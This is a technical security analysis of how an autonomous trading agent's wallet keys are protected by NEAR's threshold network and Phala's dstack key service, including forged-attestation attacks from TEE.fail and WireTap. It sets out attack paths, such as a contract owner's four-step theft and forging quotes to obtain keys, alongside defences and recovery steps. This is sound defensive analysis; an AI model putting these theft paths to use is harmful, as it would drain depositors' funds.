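| 21 November 2025 | 9 | 6 | The operator of `lifted-mainnet.near` left |
| 3 March 2026 | 8 | 5 | HOT left |

The existing operators vote on-chain to add or remove a node or change the threshold. As members left, the operators lowered the threshold from seven in October 2025 to five, so a thief now needs fewer shares. Anyone can read the current numbers by calling the `state` method of the contract `v1.signer`.

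The network replaces its shares whenever its membership changes, but alinush found no case of the same group refreshing them. An attacker could have combined shares stolen at any time in the 102 days between 21 November and 3 March. alinush calls the lack of regular rotation deeply concerning, and points out that the code for it already exists and would be easy to run on a schedule.

A threshold also makes the key easier to lose than full copies do. If four of NEAR's eight operators permanently lost their shares, the other four couldn't sign anything, and the money in every wallet that depends on the network would be stuck. If the four were only offline, signing would resume when one of them returned.

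### What honest nodes do for the contract's owner

The agent contract determines which version of the trading agent is legitimate, and the contract's owner controls the list of approved measurements. Neither the threshold nor the node operators determine this. NEAR says the owner "should usually be a multisig", but one person's account also works.

A dishonest owner could therefore take the money much as they could under Phala's on-chain KMS, by approving a new version that transfers it to the owner's account. That version would register with a valid attestation and request the transfer, and the contract would forward the request. Eight honest nodes would sign the transfer because the request came from an authorised contract.

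The owner's actions would be more visible than under dstack, though, because signature requests go through the blockchain, while a dstack KMS releases keys without leaving a public trace. The owner also never gets the key, so if the other signers of a multisig discover the malicious version and remove it, that version can't sign again. Under dstack, a thief who has copied the wallet key can still use it a year later. If the contract allows only trades on one exchange, the network won't receive a request to sign the transfer.

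These limits hold only while nobody can replace the agent contract's code. On NEAR, anyone with a full-access key to the contract's account can replace it with code that requests signatures without checking for an enclave. Depositors should check the account's access keys as well as the list of measurements.

Confidential key derivation gives the owner an even shorter path, because the network's contract identifies an application only by the account that calls it. The developer's contract is the only part of the system that verifies the attestation. A developer who can change that contract could get the trading agent's key as follows:

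1. Replace the contract with a version that skips the attestation check.
2. Generate a key pair on a laptop and send the public half through the contract.
3. Wait for the nodes to derive the usual key and encrypt it to the laptop.
4. Decrypt the key and spend the money.

This theft involves no enclave and no dishonest node. NEAR One's attacker model includes developers who want other applications' secrets, even with the help of *t* − 1 malicious nodes, but doesn't mention developers who want their own application's key. The theft would leave public evidence in the form of a change to the contract and a key request made when the agent hadn't restarted. The encrypted key would look the same as usual.

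OutLayer, a service that keeps wallet keys and secrets for agents, runs on Phala Cloud or self-hosted dstack. OutLayer explains that each time its key program starts, the program gets a 32-byte master key from NEAR's network and derives the wallet keys from it inside one enclave. Anyone who broke into that enclave would get the master key without attacking any of NEAR's nodes. OutLayer also lets a customer create a separate vault with its own master key. According to OutLayer's *MPC Vaults*, the customer's NEAR account can later take over the vault, get the same master key from the network and "use the master manually".

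This protects customers if OutLayer closes. But if the trading agent's developer owns the vault, depositors are trusting the developer with the wallet key, no matter how many nodes hold shares of NEAR's secret.

Closing the owner's path to the key requires restricting the contract. NEAR One suggests contracts that request a key only after a deadline or the end of a vote, and a developer could delay new versions of the agent in the same way. If nobody can change the contract or its list, the owner loses this path, and only people who can gather enough shares could take the key from outside the agent.

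### When several shares fail together

Any five of NEAR's eight operators could pool their shares, calculate the master secret on a laptop and use it to sign for any wallet on the network. Unlike a dishonest contract owner, they would leave no trace on the blockchain until they moved the money. There are 56 possible groups of five. If NEAR One and Aurora cooperated, they would need only three of the other six operators.

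Enclaves can make this harder, because an operator whose node runs in Intel TDX shouldn't be able to read its own share. But on 1 May 2026, alinush found that enclave-backed nodes were switched off on NEAR's main network. Any operator with full control of its server could presumably have copied its share. NEAR One's overview now shows a live count of the nodes that run in enclaves.

A threshold of five protects the key only if no single person, company or flaw can expose five shares. The operators have several things in common:

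- **Software.** All eight run NEAR's node software. alinush notes that the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in the release process that could have let an attacker publish a malicious program, though the auditors considered the attack difficult. If five operators had installed such a program, it could have sent out their shares without any of them being dishonest. The flaw isn't among the four audit findings that alinush lists as still unaddressed.
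- **Money.** Ternullo and Cole (2026), in *HSP-007*, proposed paying each operator up to 4,600 NEAR tokens a month from a common fund, replacing grants that had come partly from Cole's company, Proximity Labs. NEAR One monitors the operators' uptime, on which the payments depend, and runs a node itself. This doesn't give NEAR One anyone's share, but it could make operators reluctant to refuse its requests.
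- **Hardware.** The same proposal prepares operators for a move to TDX and lists cloud providers with suitable machines. If several operators choose the same provider, its staff will have physical access to several nodes. And if all the nodes use Intel's chips, one method of extracting secrets from those chips could work on every node.

Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) built a threshold signing service inside enclaves because splitting a key still leaves each share exposed to the software and infrastructure that handle it. Their tests ran as many as 40 participants on four hosts. That setup is reasonable for measuring speed, but in a real service with ten participants on each host, anyone who broke into one host's enclaves would get ten shares. The security of a threshold service therefore depends more on the number of independent operators and machines than on the number of nodes.

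If Phala ran all five nodes of a three-of-five KMS under dstack's planned design, an outsider would have to break into three enclaves instead of one, but a court order to Phala would still reach all five shares. A stronger arrangement would give no single company, data centre or type of chip more than two shares.

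## What forged attestation does to a key service

Contracts, multisigs and threshold networks control which code may receive an agent's keys, but most of them rely on quotes to identify the code requesting them. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone who can open one suitable server can produce quotes with any contents. With such a quote, an attacker might get the trading agent's wallet key without needing a dishonest signer, a new compose hash or a bug in dstack.

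### What the researchers obtained

WireTap and TEE.fail both use a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The processor encrypts enclave memory, but it always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out a secret key. Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto, Stephan van Schaik, Christina Garman and Daniel Genkin worked on both attacks, along with several colleagues. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, reports that the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

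The details below also draw on Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, and on *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain project that uses enclaves.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Enclaves attacked | SGX | SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| Hardware | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory |
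| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Targets | Phala's older network, Secret Network, Crust, IntegriTEE | dstack applications, Secret Network, BuilderNet, Automata's on-chain quote verifier |

TEE.fail matters more for dstack, which runs on TDX. The signature on a TDX quote traces back to the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine that had all of Intel's current security fixes. They could use it on any computer to sign quotes containing any measurements. According to the survey, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification with the status "UpToDate", so a contract that refuses machines without current fixes would not have stopped them.

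The researchers tested the forgery on two dstack applications, a host for Jupyter programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed attestation while running without any protection. They also passed off evidence from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. They conclude that the attack breaks TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

Secret Network, a blockchain for contracts with confidential data, has one master key, and each validator keeps a copy in an enclave. This resembles a dstack KMS in which every node has a full copy of the root key. WireTap used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and received its "consensus seed", the secret from which the network derives its keys. TEE.fail read a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key without forging an attestation, so better protection for Intel's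 signing keys would not have prevented this attack.

### From a forged quote to the trading agent's keys

The researchers do not report using a forged quote to get keys from a dstack KMS, but dstack's design suggests that this would work. The attacker would take the trading agent's App ID and an approved compose hash from the blockchain, generate a TLS key pair on a laptop, and forge a quote containing the right measurements and the hash of the laptop's public key. The KMS would verify the signature, find the compose hash on the agent's list and, unless the list of machines stopped the request, send the agent's signing key to the laptop. The attacker could then compute the wallet key and spend the money.

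The real agent would keep running, and the blockchain would show no sign of the attack until the money moved. An agent without an owner would be just as exposed, because the attacker uses code the contract already allows.

An attacker could also pose as a new KMS node. An existing node sends both root keys to any new node whose quote shows an approved KMS build, so a successful forgery would expose the wallets of all agents on that service, including those that join later. This is also an inference for dstack, though the researchers did much the same to Secret's test network. dstack's shared contract must approve the new node's machine as well as its code. A self-hosted service whose authorization server checks only the KMS measurement would lack the machine check.

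### What "solely for measuring" means after TEE.fail

Zhou and colleagues write that their KMS relies on the enclave "solely for measuring the executable". That reliance is enough to expose the root keys, because a KMS node hands them over based on a measurement, which a forged quote can falsify. The attacker doesn't have to break into that node or find a flaw in its code.

The paper is dated 23 September 2025, a week before WireTap. It lists running an application on unprotected hardware with faked attestation as a threat, and says hardware-backed TDX quotes prevent it. TEE.fail demonstrated this attack five weeks later. The paper doesn't contradict itself, because its analysis excludes direct attacks on the hardware. But its claim therefore holds only if nobody attacks the hardware, which is a much larger assumption than the word "solely" suggests.

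Splitting the root key would not necessarily help. If the nodes gave a share to any newcomer with a valid quote, an attacker could forge quotes for enough newcomers to collect the threshold number of shares.

A KMS that accepts any valid quote also depends on the security of far more hardware than its own. An attacker needs only one vulnerable Intel server, which can be anywhere in the world and could even be bought second-hand.

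### No repair from the chip makers

Intel's announcement on TEE.fail repeats that its enclaves' protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind. According to the announcement, the researchers extended their work to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Vulnerable servers will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

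Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because it encrypted the same data differently each time. Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and could sue if an employee tampered with one. It suits dstack much less well, because people choose dstack to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a node or began to.

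### Restricting keys to listed machines

Since nobody can repair the chips, a KMS needs to check which machine signed a quote as well as what the quote contains. dstack's contracts can do this with their lists of device IDs. Phala's *Device Management* gives the formula:

device_id = SHA-256(PPID)

The Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) identifies one machine. It appears in the certificate that Intel issues for that machine's PCK, and this certificate normally comes with the quote. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that a stolen key therefore remains tied to the machine it came from.

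Suppose the trading agent's contract lists machines A and B, and an attacker extracts the PCK of their own server, C. The attacker can forge a quote containing the agent's App ID and compose hash, but Intel's certificate identifies C as the signer, so the KMS rejects it. Copying A's PPID from one of A's quotes doesn't help, because the attacker can't sign as A without A's key. As long as the KMS takes the PPID from Intel's certificate, the list stops any attacker who can't access a listed machine.

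The outcome is less clear if the owner turns on `allowAnyDevice`. Phala tells developers that "any" means any machine in its own fleet that the KMS already trusts, not any enclave machine on the internet. But when Phala explains what happens at boot, it describes only checking the quote and reading the application contract, not checking whether the machine belongs to the fleet. If that explanation is complete, a forged quote from any Intel server would pass. Owners can avoid this uncertainty by leaving the setting off.

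The list doesn't stop someone with physical access to a listed machine, such as its host. That person could extract the machine's PCK, forge quotes that match the list, and keep using them from elsewhere. Sakurai explicitly excludes such attackers and leaves physical security to the organisation that runs the machine.

The host might be able to take a key without a forged quote. On AMD hardware, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine as it made ECDSA signatures, the type that Ethereum accounts use. They attacked the OpenSSL library, so the result may not apply to every wallet program, but it suggests that a host could take an agent's key while the agent was trading.

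The host of a KMS that uses dstack's local key provider may have another way to get the root keys. The provider releases a disk key when it receives a quote with the right measurements from the same machine. A host who had extracted that machine's PCK could probably forge the KMS's quote, unlock a copy of its disk and read both root keys. This too is an inference that the researchers did not demonstrate.

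TEE.fail gives a dishonest contract owner a less visible way to take the trading agent's wallet than approving malicious code. The owner could extract the PCK from a server at home, add that server with `addDevice`, and forge a quote with a compose hash that depositors have already reviewed. The only public sign before the theft would be a `DeviceAdded` event, which an ordinary move to a new server also produces.

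Depositors would struggle to tell the difference, because the contract stores only a hash and Phala shows a machine's PPID only to customers who may deploy to it. They should be as suspicious of an unexplained machine as of an unexplained compose hash, and a timelock should delay the addition of either. The same applies to the shared contract, where Phala's signers could add a KMS machine and pass it off as running a build they had approved long ago.

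A BIOS update, a microcode update or a new motherboard can give a machine a new PPID. The trading agent then can't restart there until its owner adds the new device ID, and a 48-hour timelock would keep it offline for two days. If the agent has no owner and its device list contains only that machine, it can never restart. Removing the old device ID, which Phala describes as optional, should be routine after TEE.fail because somebody may have extracted a key that Intel certified under the old PPID.

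A list of machines doesn't protect against Intel, which keeps copies of its processors' provisioning secrets and should be able to compute the key of a listed machine. The Ritual engineer suggests that a secret US government order could force a chip maker to hand over such keys, and calls the idea speculative but structurally sound. In that scenario, the government would also need the cloud operator's help to read an enclave's data. But the signing key alone might be enough to attack a key service, because a KMS sends keys over the network to anyone who presents a valid quote.

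### Revoking a stolen signing key

Intel can also revoke a machine's certificate if someone steals its key. TEE.fail included a bot that generated fake quotes with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that these quotes would fail, and told everyone who verifies quotes to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A verifier with an older list would still accept the fake quotes, and the sample verification tool that came with the bot contained an older list.

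An out-of-date copy is still better than none, and dstack's verification code had ignored these lists until zkSecurity pointed this out earlier that year.

Revocation worked in this case because the researchers had publicised what they were doing. If a thief used a stolen key just once, to get the trading agent's wallet key, Intel would have no reason to look for the stolen key, and the thief would still have the wallet key even if Intel later revoked the certificate. The agent's owner can act sooner than Intel by removing a suspect machine from the contract, unless a timelock delays removals too.

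### Evidence of where a machine is

A device ID doesn't reveal who can physically reach the machine. Several projects try to supply that information. One is Proof of Cloud, an alliance that Secret Labs launched with Phala, NEAR, Oasis, Nillion and others. (It shares its name with the paper *Proof of Cloud*, which describes a technical protocol.)

The alliance keeps a register of chip identifiers and physical locations. According to Sakurai, adding a machine takes a majority vote, and verifiers fetch the list from a centrally managed database. The Ritual engineer found that only the lowest of three planned levels was in operation. At that level, people confirm in person that a machine is under a particular provider's control. The higher levels would add evidence from a security chip and continuous monitoring. The public couldn't yet query the register, and smart contracts couldn't read it.

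*Proof of Cloud* describes a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the TDX quote with evidence from the data centre's TPM. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares DCEA with Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a simpler method from Intel. Under POE, the data centre's owner signs a statement containing a machine's identifier, and a verifier checks that the same identifier accompanies the quote. DCEA can also detect a tampered hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, but it is harder to deploy.

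Sakurai's TEE Anchor resembles POE but also works with AMD and Arm processors, and any organisation can issue the certificates. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel hardware, while the TPM evidence for DCEA takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Speed hardly matters for an agent that requests its keys only at boot. Sakurai's more serious objection is that a TPM can have its own vulnerabilities, so relying on one gives attackers another component to attack.

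All of these methods depend on the honesty of whoever vouches for the machine. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a data centre operator who removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine could keep producing valid evidence until its endorsement expired or the operator updated the inventory.

Phala's description of the boot check doesn't mention the Proof of Cloud register, so the register may not be consulted before a dstack agent receives its keys. An investor can look up the trading agent's server in the register, but won't learn whether a laptop has obtained the same keys. The register would protect the keys only if the agent's owner approved no machine outside it and Phala did the same for KMS nodes.

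Guards and locked doors also help only against attacks that need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed for a chip's attestation keys. An intruder who took over such a server remotely might be able to forge its attestation evidence. A KMS that accepts only Intel quotes is not exposed to this attack. Services that have moved to AMD, such as Lit Chipotle, need to know which generation of processor they use.

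### How Phala responded

On the day WireTap appeared, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down its remaining SGX machines in favour of TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail disproved that claim four weeks later. Phala also told customers that WireTap didn't affect dstack, because dstack wasn't based on SGX. WireTap had attacked only older DDR4 servers, but dstack did depend on SGX, because an Intel SGX enclave holds the PCK behind every TDX quote and dstack's local key provider is an SGX enclave.

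Phala's defence of its older network was stronger. A closed group of nodes held that network's master key, and no new nodes had joined since the network began. A forged quote doesn't help an attacker join a group that isn't admitting new nodes.

After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) told its cloud customers that they were "fully protected" and didn't need to do anything. It said the attack had "no feasible path" because its servers were at OVH and other professionally run data centres with biometric access controls and video surveillance. This is a fair answer to the risk of a stranger tampering with Phala's servers, although an insider might need only about 15 minutes. It doesn't address forged quotes from someone else's server, but device lists do, so any customer who had turned on `allowAnyDevice` had a good reason to turn it off.

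An attacker with forged attestation doesn't need to redirect users' traffic to steal secrets from a KMS, because the attacker starts the connection and the KMS sends the secrets. Secret Labs argued that outsiders would gain nothing from attacking its hosted enclaves unless they could redirect users' traffic to a fake server, which may be true of a service that waits for users to send it data.

### Recovering after the root key leaks

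Zhou and colleagues describe how the service replaces the root key if Phala discovers that someone has copied it. The service generates a new root key, and both keys remain valid during a handover period while applications re-encrypt their data. The service then destroys the old key.

The service must first remove the compromised machine from its lists. Otherwise, the attacker could use another forged quote to request the new root key.

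Re-encryption works because the trading agent can have both disk keys at once. It reads its data with the old key and writes it back with the new one, and the old key can't open the result. But the thief can still read any copy of the disk made before re-encryption.

The wallet has no equivalent of re-encryption. An Ethereum address comes from the account's private key *k*:

address = last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(*k*·*G*)

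Here *G* is the curve's standard starting point, and Keccak-256 is the hash function that Ethereum uses. A new root key changes *k* and therefore the address, but the money stays at the old address. The blockchain has no record of the KMS or of the old key's leak.

Both the agent and the thief can sign during the handover period, so it gives the agent no advantage. When it ends, the service destroys its copy of the old root key, but the thief still has one. If the agent restarts after that without having moved its money, only the thief will be able to spend it.

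| What the leak exposed | What the agent can do | What the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Re-encrypt it with a new key | The contents of any earlier copy |
| Secret settings | Encrypt new settings with a new key | The old passwords, until someone changes them |
| Certificates | Get new ones from the new root | A means of impersonating the agent to anyone who still accepts the old root |
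| Wallet | Open a new one at a new address | Full control of the old address |

The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. The agent sends its money to an address that doesn't depend on the leaked root key, such as a multisig that the depositors agreed on beforehand.
2. The owners of the contracts remove the compromised machine, and the KMS nodes download Intel's latest revocation list.
3. The KMS nodes generate a new root key, and the shared contract publishes its public half with a new quote.
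4. The agent gets its new keys, re-encrypts its disk and opens a new wallet.
5. The signers of the multisig send the money to the new wallet, and the developer changes every password that the agent had stored.
6. The service destroys the old root key.

The first step, the emergency transfer, can't wait for a timelock, so the developer has to write it into the agent in advance. Even then, the developer may not learn of a leak until after a theft.

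An agent can keep its address after a key leak if its money is in a smart contract that records which key may sign for it. Someone can then replace the recorded key without moving the money. But the contract has to give somebody the power to replace the key, and whoever has that power could also choose a key of their own.
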